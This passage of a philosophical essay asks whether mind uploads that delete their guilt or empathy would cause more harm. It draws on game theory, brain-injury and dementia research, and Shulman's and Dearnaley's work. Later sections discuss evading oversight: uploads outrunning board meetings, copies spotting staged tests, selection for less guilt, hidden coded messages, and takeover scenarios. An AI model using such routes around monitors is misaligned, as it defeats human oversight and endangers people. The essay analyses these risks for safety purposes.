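Rosenstock and O'Connor use evolutionary game theory to ask when guilt-prone agents would survive among agents without guilt. In their model, pairs of agents play a game over many rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Strategies that score well become more common.

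Agents sometimes defect by accident. Some agents never forgive a defection, so one accident can ruin a long partnership. Guilt-prone agents apologise after an accident, at some loss to themselves, and forgive others who apologise. "Fakers" defect and apologise every time.

In a rough calculation with the model's payoffs, ignoring accidents, guilt-prone agents outscore fakers if apologising loses enough points or if fake apologies fail often enough. Suppose each round has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, so that the game lasts 20 rounds on average. Two guilt-prone agents would get about 40 points each. A faker whose apologies always worked would get 3 points a round minus the points lost by apologising, so it would do better than they do unless each apology lost it at least 1 point. But if one fake apology in ten fails, and the partner then stops cooperating for good, the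 faker gets about 34 points even if apologising loses it nothing.

The simulations by Rosenstock and O'Connor fit this pattern. When fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt-prone agents were most likely to take over if each apology, real or fake, lost the agent 0.4 points. When fakes worked 90 per cent of the time, the best penalty was 0.2 points, and when fakes worked less often than that, any penalty only hurt the guilt-prone agents. They also did better when partnerships lasted longer. But a population made up entirely of defectors was always stable, because a few guilt-prone newcomers would find nobody to cooperate with.

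Cimpeanu and colleagues ask whether it matters whom one feels guilty towards. Some of their agents feel guilty whenever they defect, while others feel guilty only if their partner feels guilty about defecting too. When every agent can meet every other, the first kind die out, because they start cooperating with guiltless partners who go on exploiting them. The second kind can survive, but they have to pay the cost of finding out how their partners feel. They tend to beat guiltless defectors in a large population if

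γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

where γ is the cost of feeling guilty, γₛ is the cost of keeping track of the partner's feelings, Ω is the number of rounds, c is what cooperating costs and b is what it gives the partner. With ten rounds, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the condition becomes γ + 11γₛ < 9. Keeping track of other people's feelings therefore has to be cheap.

Guilt also has to lower an agent's payoff by at least about as much as cooperating does. Otherwise the agents who reform lose out to agents who feel guilty, punish themselves and carry on defecting. The trust game has the same problem when g is only 2. The upload that feels bad about every plant closure but keeps closing plants may already be in this position.

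Guilt-prone agents survive more easily when agents interact only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had many connections. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met other cooperative agents, so even some that felt guilty towards everyone survived.

These models calculate how guilt affects the agent that has it, not anyone the agent might harm. Guilt benefits an agent that needs long partnerships with others who can stop cooperating. A powerful upload may need small suppliers as little as the humans in Hume's example needed the weaker creatures, and that is when it would most want to delete its guilt.

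The agents in these models don't feel anything. They apologise, accept losses and change what they do, so an agent with a firm policy of apologising and reforming would do just as well in the simulations as one that felt guilty. Rosenstock and O'Connor say that an organism doesn't need guilt to behave altruistically, and that they are trying to explain only why humans might have evolved to feel it. The philosopher Charles Kurth makes a similar complaint about a different evolutionary account, which he thinks is too vague to distinguish guilt from shame.

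### Harman's guilt-free morality

In *Guilt-Free Morality* (2009), Gilbert Harman thinks that someone can accept a moral standard by intending to live up to it, even if they wouldn't feel guilty about breaking it. If they fail, they can admit it, make amends and resolve to do better without tormenting themselves. People often assume that accepting a standard requires being prone to guilt, and some philosophers define morality partly in terms of guilt. Allan Gibbard, for example, defines a wrong act roughly as one that it would make sense for the agent to feel guilty about and for others to resent.

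Harman's good person can still be compassionate, so they resemble an upload whose guilt has been removed more closely than Kant's cold benefactor does. The evidence on delinquency allows for many such people. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.278 between guilt-proneness and delinquency would mean that about 41 per cent of the less guilt-prone half of the population was also in the less delinquent half.

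Some of the evidence that guilt restrains people may actually support Harman. Tangney and her colleagues usually measure guilt-proneness by describing everyday mishaps and asking people how they would react, and many of the answers that count as guilt are about wanting to put things right. Someone who calmly intended to repair any damage they did could score as very guilt-prone. If that intention is what keeps people out of jail, an upload might be able to delete the painful feeling and keep the intention.

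But Harman needs only to show that a good person without guilt is possible. Such a person has presumably spent years learning to behave well without it. An upload with Ruth's conscience has relied on guilt since childhood, and might not learn how guilt had shaped its behavior until after deleting it.

### Whether intentions and commitments could replace guilt

Suppose the upload in the trust game cannot feel guilt but has resolved to keep its promise to the supplier. Once the supplier has bought the machine, the upload can get 8 by breaking the promise or 5 by keeping it. If it cares only about money, nothing stops it from reconsidering. If it cares more about the supplier, or about keeping its word, than about the extra 3, it will keep the promise. An intention can therefore replace expected guilt if something the upload still values supports it.

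David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argues that even self-interested people have reason to become the sort of people who keep agreements with others who do the same, since they will get better deals. This is much like Frank's argument with a policy in place of an emotion, and it also depends on other people being able to tell who has the policy. The usual objection is that once the supplier has bought the machine, a self-interested agent does better by breaking the agreement, whatever policy it adopted earlier. Guilt avoids this objection because it makes breaking the promise worse for the agent at the moment of choice. It also tends to hurt even when the person has thought of a clever reason why this case is an exception. An upload with only a policy would lack that protection, and it would be very good at thinking of such reasons.

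The upload could also bind itself with a deposit. Suppose it leaves 4 with a third party, who will give the money to the supplier if the company breaks its promise. Breaking the promise would then be worth only 4 to the company, which is less than 5, and the supplier would lose nothing. This works even if the upload has no conscience. But somebody has to notice the breach and be able to prove it, and the upload must not be powerful enough to take its deposit back. A deposit would not have stopped Ruth from lying to her director, because nobody else knew whose mistake it was.

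A good policy might repair harm better than guilt does. The upload could estimate how much each closure harms everyone affected, including people who never wrote to complain, and compensate them from the company's profits. Somebody like Priya wouldn't have to pay. But the upload would still have to keep paying, and after the guilt edit it could cut the payments a little every year without feeling guilty.

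## What happens when adults lose moral emotions

Psychopathy begins in childhood, but an upload would delete its guilt as an adult, after decades with it. Adults whose emotions change after a brain injury or in early dementia are a closer comparison. If people need moral emotions only while they are learning morality, these adults should behave much as they did before, but they should behave worse if people also need the emotions to keep behaving well.

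Tumour damage is still only a rough comparison for editing an upload. The edit would remove one emotion and leave the rest alone, while a tumour damages whatever is next to it.

### Patient EVR

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the front of the brain, above the eye sockets. It seems to link the thought of doing something with the feelings that similar actions led to in the past. If Ruth feels uneasy when she thinks about lying to her director, this region is probably helping to produce the unease.

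In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had lost much of this region on both sides. He had been a successful accountant with a wife and children before an operation at 35 to remove a brain tumour. Afterwards he was still very intelligent, but he couldn't keep a job, and choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a second marriage.

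Damasio's group tested EVR's moral knowledge and found little wrong with it. He could think of several ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict how each would turn out. On Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, he reasoned at least as well as most adults. Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994), which calls him Elliot, reports that he had noticed he no longer felt strongly about things that used to stir strong feelings in him.

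EVR made a mess of his life, but he doesn't seem to have become cruel, and he hurt himself most. This seems typical. By 1999 the same group, at the University of Iowa, had studied more than 25 people who had suffered similar damage as adults. Once the period just after the injury was over, these patients generally didn't steal or attack anyone. They were impulsive, which sometimes put other people at risk, but they more often hurt themselves through bad decisions.

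A larger study did find more aggression. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 who had none, using reports from family and friends. The men with ventromedial damage were the most aggressive. *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia*, a review that covers the study, puts the increase at about 10 per cent for men whose damage was limited to the frontal lobes. Most of it consisted of angry confrontations rather than assaults. A short temper has little to do with calmly ruining a supplier, and none of the four edits would make an upload irritable.

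### Injuries in infancy

Damage to the same region has much worse effects if it happens early in life. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others in the Iowa group described two young adults who had suffered it as babies. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who turned out fine.

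The woman stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and was arrested several times for shoplifting. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man ran up debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them, and neither he nor the woman showed any guilt.

In one card game, some packs pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Most people gradually learn to avoid the bad packs and start to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Like EVR and the other patients injured as adults, the two young adults kept choosing the bad packs and never developed this warning sweat. They also did badly on Kohlberg's dilemmas, where they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. The patients injured as adults could still reason about these dilemmas normally.

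Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found a similar contrast in a larger group. They presented simple stories in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or physically hurting another person. People whose ventromedial damage began in childhood or adolescence were more likely than others to approve of these selfish acts, while people injured as adults rejected them as often as anyone else.

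The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* compares psychopathy to the effects of early damage to that region, though it adds that typical psychopaths don't have this damage. If the comparison is right, an upload that edited itself as an adult should turn out more like EVR than like the people researchers assess with Hare's checklist.

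It is not clear why early damage is so much worse. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests two possible reasons. Other parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop properly. Or the region may help children learn which feelings go with which situations, and other areas may then store what they have learned. An adult who loses the region could still draw on that learning. Either explanation would make editing an adult upload less worrying.

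But only two of the patients were injured as babies, and clinicians are more likely to hear about an old head injury if the person keeps getting into trouble. Adults may also lose less feeling. The Iowa group had the impression that patients injured as adults still showed more guilt and remorse than the two injured as babies, although they hadn't measured this. If so, some of the adults may have behaved decently because they still felt guilt.

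### Harming one person to help several

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that, in several experiments, adults with ventromedial damage were more willing than other people to endorse hurting one person to help a greater number, as in the footbridge dilemma. Healthy people who sweat more when they consider such an act are less likely to endorse it, and the patients endorsed it without this reaction.

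These patients' answers aren't necessarily mistaken, but they matter for an upload that runs a company. The upload would usually be deciding whether to do something like close a plant so that the rest of the company could do better, and only rarely whether to hurt someone purely for its own benefit. With a few hundred thousand employees, it could nearly always find a larger number of people who would gain from a closure. If its judgement changed as these patients' did, it might still be shocked by a manager who stole from the till, but close plants much more readily.

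These are answers to questions about imaginary trolleys, and nobody knows how well they predict what the patients would do.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Some dementias erode moral emotions over several years. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, often when people are in their fifties or sixties. Doctors treat an early loss of sympathy or empathy as one of its signs. Patients can still have a fairly good memory when their families no longer recognise their behaviour.

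Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, looked for criminal behaviour among 2,397 patients. MDedge reports that 37.4 per cent of the 171 patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia had done something criminal, compared with 7.7 per cent of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. The patients with the behavioural variant stole, broke traffic laws, made sexual advances, trespassed and urinated in public. The offences by patients with Alzheimer's were mostly traffic violations caused by confusion.

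Some of these patients know their actions are wrong. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease With Criminal and Socially Inappropriate Behavior…*, reviewed the medical records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. Among the 119 with some form of frontotemporal dementia, 42 per cent had behaved criminally, most of them more than once. When asked, several could say that their conduct was inappropriate, but they continued and made excuses for it. A few of the offences were serious, including sexual abuse and blackmailing younger relatives to pay off debts.

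Knowing that an act is wrong, even after believing it for fifty years, doesn't always stop someone whose feelings have faded. This supports the restraint view, but it worries me less than it would if these patients had lost only their feelings, because their offences mostly look like failures of self-control.

 

The location of the damage also matters. In frontotemporal dementia, one of several proteins builds up in the brain. Among 119 Swedish patients, 6 of the 44 whose protein was tau had behaved criminally, compared with 44 of the other 75. Many of the tau patients had diseases that mainly damage structures deep in the middle of the brain, while the others had more damage in the cortex, including areas that support empathy. So dementia in general doesn't explain the offences. But the areas that support empathy also support self-control, so we can't tell from this comparison which loss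 was responsible.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies from several countries. On average, 52.8 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia had shown criminal behaviour, compared with 12.3 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. In studies that used the same method for both groups, the odds were about eight times higher in the behavioural variant. However, criminal behaviour was defined broadly enough to include urinating in public, and most offences were minor.

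Most patients with frontotemporal dementia who offended had no earlier criminal record. In a Finnish study of about 90,000 people with various dementias, those with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, crimes fell, and most patient groups committed fewer than the general population. Schroeter and colleagues don't establish why. Patients become less capable as the disease progresses, and families probably take away the car keys and the bank card after the diagnosis. An upload that grew more callous would stay just as capable, and there might be nobody able to take anything away from it.

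### Injuries that precede crime

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017) mapped the brain injuries of 17 people who turned to crime after being injured, to find what the injuries had in common. The injuries were in several different places, so the researchers used scans of healthy people to work out which other regions each injured area normally communicates with. All 17 injured areas belonged to one network, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobes. Another 23 cases, in which it was less certain that the injury came before the crime, gave a similar result.

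Darby and colleagues then compared this network with those that healthy people use for various mental tasks. It matched the networks for moral decisions and for weighing rewards and punishments, but not those for empathy or self-control. This suggests that losing affective empathy doesn't cause injured people's crimes, which would make the empathy edit look safer. It also suggests that poor self-control isn't the whole explanation.

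Neither conclusion is secure. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 injuries with a different method and found a network associated with reading emotion in faces. The individual injuries overlapped only weakly on its maps, so they may not all lead to crime in the same way.

The 17 people were also in the study because they had committed crimes, so the study can't show how many people with the same injuries never did. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to publish a case only when an injury seems to have changed someone's behaviour. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* describes 47 people who became aggressive after damage to a network centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Criminal behaviour was reported in 25 of them and not in the other 22. Researchers had selected these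 people for aggression, so criminal behaviour is presumably much less common among all patients with such damage.

### Rats that stopped avoiding harm

No researcher could ethically remove an adult's moral emotions to see what happens, but Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, did something comparable with rats. A rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once it had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers changed that lever so that it also gave an electric shock to a rat next door. They measured how far each rat moved away from the lever with the index

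(B − S) / (B + S),

where B is the share of presses on that lever before the shocks began and S is the share afterwards. A rat that went from 80 per cent to 40 per cent would score one third, and a rat that didn't change would score zero.

On average, the rats chose the harmful lever less often, though only 9 of the 24 in the main experiment changed more than chance would explain. Other rats still avoided it when it gave two pellets instead of one, but not when it gave three.

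The researchers then injected a drug into the anterior cingulate cortex to temporarily silence neurons there. This region, near the middle of the brain, responds both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The 11 drugged rats went on pressing the harmful lever, while 12 rats injected with salt water moved away from it. When some of the drugged rats later had a chance to switch levers for extra food, they seemed to do so about as well as the others, so the drug probably hadn't just made them inflexible. But that test involved only 13 rats. The evidence for the main result isn't very strong either, since the researchers calculated that the data were about three times more likely if the drug reduced switching than if it didn't.

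The experiment may be better evidence about the distress edit than about the empathy edit. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues point out that the rats may simply have found their neighbours' squeals unpleasant, or been afraid for themselves, without caring about the neighbours. If so, the drug removed something like personal distress, and the rats then did more harm. That is a reason to be careful with the distress edit, which otherwise looks mild. But people, unlike rats, have principles, so a person who no longer minded the squeals might still refuse to press the lever.

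Habit also made a difference. The researchers trained another 21 rats for longer, until they strongly preferred one lever, and these rats showed no significant tendency to abandon it when pressing it began to hurt their neighbours. An upload might likewise keep its decent habits after an edit, but it might also keep harmful ones, such as closing plants.

### What else the damage takes away

The human patients lost more than moral emotions. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* notes that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, still know social norms but have trouble changing their behaviour when it stops being rewarded or starts being punished, even when they understand the rules of the task. The more trouble they have, the less inhibited they tend to be. A man who shoplifts in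 front of a security guard may lack guilt, but he also seems to lack an ordinary fear of getting caught.

These extra losses could make the patients either more or less harmful than an edited upload. Poor self-control makes someone more likely to attempt a harmful act, while poor planning makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Poor planning also rules out harm that takes months of preparation. EVR, for example, couldn't have run a company well enough to ruin its suppliers on purpose. So the rarity of calculated cruelty among these patients doesn't show that an upload with intact planning would avoid it.

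Another difficulty is that years of habit could hide a slow decline. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person who has lost the feelings behind a principle loses half of its restraining effect every H years. After t years, the share left would be

(1/2)^(t/H).

If the half-life H were 20 years, a patient tested after two years would still have about 93 per cent of the original restraint, and a study of a few dozen people would almost certainly miss the difference. An upload running at a hundred times human speed would live through 20 years in about ten weeks. The Vietnam veterans are some evidence against a very fast decline, because Grafman's group assessed them more than a decade after their injuries and most of the extra aggression was still verbal. But many of them probably still had a good deal of guilt and compassion.

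### Whether principles outlast the feeling

Adult brain injuries support the reason view more than psychopathy does. People who have lost much of their emotional response can still explain moral rules and still condemn selfish harm in stories. Most don't start robbing or attacking people. An upload with Ruth's conscience would probably keep its principles for some time after the guilt edit and keep acting on many of them.

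The dementia patients could say that an act was wrong and then do it again, although their poor self-control makes it hard to know how much the loss of feeling contributed. Nobody has found a group of adults who lost only their guilt or only their empathy and then faced real temptations for years.

Damasio's group thinks patients like EVR fail to use what they know because they lack the feelings that normally draw a person's attention to the relevant facts in time. In a laboratory, somebody describes the problem in words and asks what to do, but in ordinary life nobody asks. If the group is right, an edited upload would have a practical reason to have another copy ask it an explicit question about each decision, such as whether closing the plant would break a promise, since EVR could answer questions like that.

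But after listing many sensible ways to deal with one social problem, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. So many of his emotions had faded that no option attracted him much more than another. An upload that had removed only its guilt would still have its ambition, so it would have less trouble deciding.

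## What power, speed and copying change

The patients with brain injuries and dementia lived among people who could stop them. Families could hide the car keys, and a shop assistant could call the police. Nearly everyone in the studies of psychopathy and guilt faced similar checks. A powerful upload might face hardly any, and it would have far more chances to hurt people. We could therefore badly misjudge what an edit would do to it if we relied on human averages.

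### How external checks hide what an emotion does

Callous people often behave well to avoid getting into trouble. Many sociopaths learn to hide their traits to escape stigma, according to Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, though it also says they tend to fear consequences less than other people do. A salesman who feels no guilt about cheating customers may still treat them fairly to keep his job. A researcher comparing him with a guilt-prone colleague would find little difference in their conduct, and might conclude that guilt has little effect on behaviour.

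Checks such as the law can also hide an emotion's effect when both would stop the same acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager has 100 chances a year to gain by hurting someone. In 90 of them, the harm is so blatant that either her guilt or the law alone would stop her. In the other ten, neither would. She would do ten harmful things a year with or without guilt, so a study of managers like her would find that guilt makes no difference. If the law stopped applying to her, she would still do ten with guilt, but 100 without it.

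The weak correlations between empathy and aggression are therefore compatible with a large effect in an agent that nobody can stop, but no study has tested whether there is one.

An upload's speed would weaken many ordinary checks. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out that automated systems already sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can react, as when rapid automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010. They are writing about AI, but an upload running at a hundred times human speed would raise the same problem. If the board overseeing it met once a month, it would live through more than eight years between meetings.

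Copying would increase the danger. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that humanity probably couldn't keep up with a vast population of fast copies. Its author expects such uploads to find a way to take all of humanity's income, and people to die out unless the uploads chose to support them. People would then have only the uploads' kindness to protect them, like Hume's weak creatures.

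### Why being human doesn't make an upload safe

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, thinks that people who hope uploads would be safer than artificial minds because they would start with human values are making a dangerous mistake. An upload would want what humans want, but wanting things for oneself is different from wanting other people to have them. Stalin had human desires, and they did not benefit the people of Russia. Dearnaley adds that humans would not have needed locks or police if they could count on one another's goodwill.

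He grants that most people have some sort of conscience and a sense of fairness, so they are less dangerous than a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. But he thinks that to have superhuman abilities safely, a mind would need to have no selfish desires at all, and would protect its own life only to keep helping others. Even very good parents aren't that selfless towards their children.

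Societies use laws to control ordinary humans, but even so, police solve surprisingly few crimes less serious than murder. Dearnaley expects that slightly superhuman abilities would turn a criminal into the kind of evil genius found in fiction, and that even a very moral upload might become an autocrat who micromanages everyone's lives. The only practical remedy he sees is a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload.

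Dearnaley doesn't believe that a powerful upload might have less reason to hurt anyone because it could soon have everything it wanted, even though virtual palaces take few resources to create. Dictators want security, admiration and obedience as well as luxury, and they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

Dearnaley's argument relies heavily on the example of dictators, and he admits that they may be a biased sample. Ruthless people may be more likely to seize power, and if so, we can't learn much from dictators about what power would do to someone like Ruth. Locks are evidence only that some people steal. But even a small chance of an upload becoming a tyrant is enough to worry about if one upload could dominate everybody else, so Dearnaley doesn't need to show that most would.

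His argument's implications for the edits are less obvious. If power corrupts people whose conscience is intact, conscience must restrain powerful people rather weakly, and deleting it would make less difference. But he also thinks conscience is part of what makes a human better than a paperclip maximizer, and the full edit would remove much of that advantage.

### Acting unseen and choosing an audience

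On Byrnes's account, a secret theft still feels wrong for a while even to someone who is sure of getting away with it, but the brain gradually unlearns a feeling that no longer predicts anything. A powerful upload could lose that feeling quickly, because it would run so fast that one month without getting caught would give it eight years' experience of getting away with it. Byrnes doesn't discuss this case, so the speed of the change is a guess.

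Powerful people may create flatterers as well as choose them. Byrnes thinks that even frank employees can become flatterers, because people care most about pleasing those they regard as important. An upload might therefore hear very little criticism even if it never sought praise, and the shame it kept after the guilt edit would then restrain it less.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how moral emotions and external checks might combine. Call any chance to gain by hurting someone a temptation. Then

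harmful acts = temptations × (1 − share stopped by emotion) × (1 − share stopped by external checks).

Every number in this table is invented.

| | Temptations | Share stopped by emotion | Share stopped by checks | Harmful acts with the emotion | Harmful acts without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| Upload | 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Upload with distant victims | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 63,000 | 90,000 |

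The emotion leads the person to resist 90 of the 100 temptations, and external checks stop nine of the remaining ten. The upload faces 100,000 temptations, a thousand times as many. That is plausible because at the earlier rate of 1,000 a day, it would reach this number in about a hundred days.

In the second row, losing the emotion multiplies the harm by ten for both the person and the upload. That factor is 1/(1 − e), where e is the share stopped by emotion, so it doesn't depend on power. Power changes the number of extra harmful acts, which is nine for the person and 81,000 for the upload. A psychologist who correctly measured the tenfold effect in people therefore couldn't tell from it how many extra harmful acts an upload would commit.

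Power also makes an upload dangerous when its emotions are left intact. The upload that keeps its emotions does 9,000 harmful things, while the person who has lost theirs does ten. Dearnaley makes roughly this point, which means that leaving an upload's conscience alone would not make it safe.

The last row is for an upload whose victims are mostly people it never sees. If its emotions stop only 30 per cent of harmful acts, removing those emotions raises the total from 63,000 to 90,000, an increase of less than half. The edit makes less difference here because the upload was already doing most of the harm it could.

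Critics of empathy can use the same row to argue for removing it, because biased empathy may also cause harmful acts, as when the upload closed plant B instead of plant A because of a single letter. If biased empathy caused more than 27,000 harmful acts, removing it would lower the total. In the second row, it would have to cause more than 81,000. The case for removing empathy is therefore strongest when empathy prevents the fewest harmful acts. This calculation doesn't support removing guilt, because Bloom and Prinz both want people to keep their guilt.

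In this model, external checks can make up for a missing emotion. If checks stopped 90 per cent of what the upload attempted, as they do for the person, the upload would do 10,000 harmful things without the emotion, close to the 9,000 it does with the emotion and weak checks. On these numbers, preserving an upload's guilt would help about as much as building a police force able to keep up with it.

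The model counts a late payment and a poisoned river as one harmful act each, although power matters partly because it makes much worse acts possible. It leaves out any repair of the harm afterwards, and the extra decisions an upload could make if guilt no longer slowed it down. It also treats emotions and checks as independent, but in the example of the manager they stopped the same acts, and on Byrnes's theory the emotion itself may fade once the checks are gone.

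The table also leaves out principles. On the reason view, an upload's principles would stop many of the same acts as its emotions, so removing the emotions would change much less than the table suggests. If principles stopped 90 per cent of the harm that got past the emotions, both before and after the edit, the second row would become 900 and 9,000. The edit would still multiply the harm by ten, but firm principles would prevent more harm than the edit added.

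### One edit in every copy

When a human executive loses all sense of guilt, the people who carry out the orders usually still have theirs. Suppose a plan to cheat pensioners needs 300 employees, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does either is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If 300 copies of one mind do the work, they will tend to decide alike, and the chance that none of them does either could be close to 99 per cent.

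Uniformity among copies can also protect people. If an upload would never cheat a pensioner, a thousand copies of it wouldn't either. But one edit could remove that restraint from all of them at once.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members would let themselves be deleted to serve the group's aims. A state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted upload. After a short period of work, it would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state to keep their loyalties from drifting. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, but could also maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

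Fresh copies would have whatever character the upload had when it was saved. If it saved itself before deleting its guilt, every fresh copy would still feel guilt. If it saved itself just after, no copy would feel guilt, but the copies' principles might last longer than those of a person who had lost the feelings behind them, because a copy that ran for only a week would never have spent more than a week without guilt.

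Copying can also weaken the fear of retaliation. Shulman imagines two states with weapons of mass destruction, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first. The victim's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would dread a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, these losses would be no worse than the routine deletion of copies, because it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the copies it lost. Compassion for the other side might then be the main restraint on attacking, and a superorganism could lack that compassion while being wholly loyal to itself.

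### Copies that feel less reluctance

An upload could lose its scruples without deciding to delete them. Shulman suggests that an organisation that tried out changes on many copies could use the best performers as templates for the next generation. A copy that keeps reopening plants because it feels guilty would look like a poor performer, so it might not be chosen.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one copy in a thousand happens to feel less guilt and gets 10 per cent more done. In each round, the company gives out computing power in proportion to output, so productive copies multiply faster. After n rounds, the ratio of low-guilt copies to the others is

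(1/999) × 1.1ⁿ.

The low-guilt copies become the majority after 73 rounds, which takes less than a year and a half at one round a week. This can happen without anyone in the company mentioning guilt.

Competition between companies would push the same way. Shulman expects an unregulated market to drive uploads' wages down to the cost of running them, so a group that was even slightly less productive might be unable to pay for its hardware. Everyone would be under pressure to adopt changes that raised output, even ones that risked insanity or altered values. A country could forbid such changes, but it might then fall behind a country that allowed them.

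Attempts to make uploads more intelligent could also change their values. Since brains are poorly understood, the easiest method might be to try random changes on many copies and keep the cleverest. A change that improves reasoning might also weaken compassion, and an intelligence test wouldn't detect that. Longer gaps between rounds of changes would help, because the improved copies could use the time to work out how to protect their values. But everyone able to run such experiments would have to wait, and the first to try them might be the least cautious. Most random changes would damage a mind, so an upload running these experiments would have to be fairly untroubled by creating and deleting damaged versions of itself.

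In their talk *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, Salamon and Shulman describe emulation as "not a stable resting point". Even if the first uploads had an ordinary conscience and never wanted to edit it, their successors might not have one.

Selection doesn't have to favour callousness. If customers could recognise guilt-prone uploads and preferred to deal with them, the market would favour them. Shulman's superorganisms also select for copies that make sacrifices for one another. But that loyalty could easily not extend beyond the group, as people's empathy often doesn't, and copies bred for devotion to one another might be worse than callous ones.

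### Whether rivals could check for guilt

Frank argues that a conscience can attract business partners, but this works only if they can tell who has one. Uploads might be easier to check than humans. Shulman suggests that testers could give copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly. Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg worries, on the uploads' behalf, that they could lack privacy and that others could copy, erase or edit them. The same access would help anyone who had to trust an upload.

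A tester could give copies of the upload many different chances to cheat a supplier unseen. If the copies behaved honestly in all n tests, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that they would cheat in fewer than about 3/n of such situations. After 1,000 honest results, that limit is 0.3 per cent. An upload that faced 100,000 such temptations could still cheat about 300 times. The calculation also assumes that the copies don't suspect a test, but a mind clever enough to run a large company would probably suspect one.

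An inspector could examine the software directly without having to fool anyone, but would need to know what guilt looks like in a brain. Comparing the upload with an older saved version might reveal a deletion, but ordinary learning also changes a brain, so the inspector would have to find one suspicious change among a huge number of innocent ones.

An imperfect inspection could still be useful. Imagine one that passes 95 per cent of uploads whose guilt is intact and 20 per cent of those that have deleted it. In the trust game, the supplier needed to be more than 44 per cent sure that the company's guilt was strong enough. If half of all uploads have deleted their guilt, an upload that passes still has it with probability

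(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83,

so the supplier can go ahead. If nine in ten have deleted it, the figure falls to about 0.35 and the supplier should refuse, even though the upload passed. The same inspection becomes less reassuring as guilt becomes rarer.

An upload could also pass a test honestly and delete its guilt the next day, so somebody would have to keep checking. Shulman proposes a method for rival superorganisms under an arms treaty. Each contributes copies to a joint team that inspects all the superorganisms, and any member can raise the alarm. The team's messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide coded information in them. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state prevents them from using what they have learned to plan an attack. In principle, a team like this could also check that no upload had deleted its guilt.

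It isn't clear that rivals would want an inspection to cover how an upload treats others. A competitor mainly wants to know whether the upload will keep their agreements. Two uploads could convince each other that they will, then cheat their suppliers together. The suppliers have the best reason to ask for an inspection, but they may be unable to insist on one, because a small firm with only one customer can't refuse to deal with that customer.

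### Screening the first uploads

Another approach is to choose the first uploads carefully. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. They want volunteers who are compassionate, able to empathise and averse to conflict, and who care more about other people's welfare than about power. They would exclude anyone with antisocial personality disorder, various other disorders, a serious brain injury or a conviction for a violent crime.

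Applicants would supply basic information and an essay on why they wanted to be uploaded. Those who remained would take a deliberately long and tedious set of personality tests. The finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford, because people find it harder to fake their personality around those they live with than on a form. Feygin and colleagues also suggest uploading several people at once, preferably AI safety researchers, in case one of them goes wrong.

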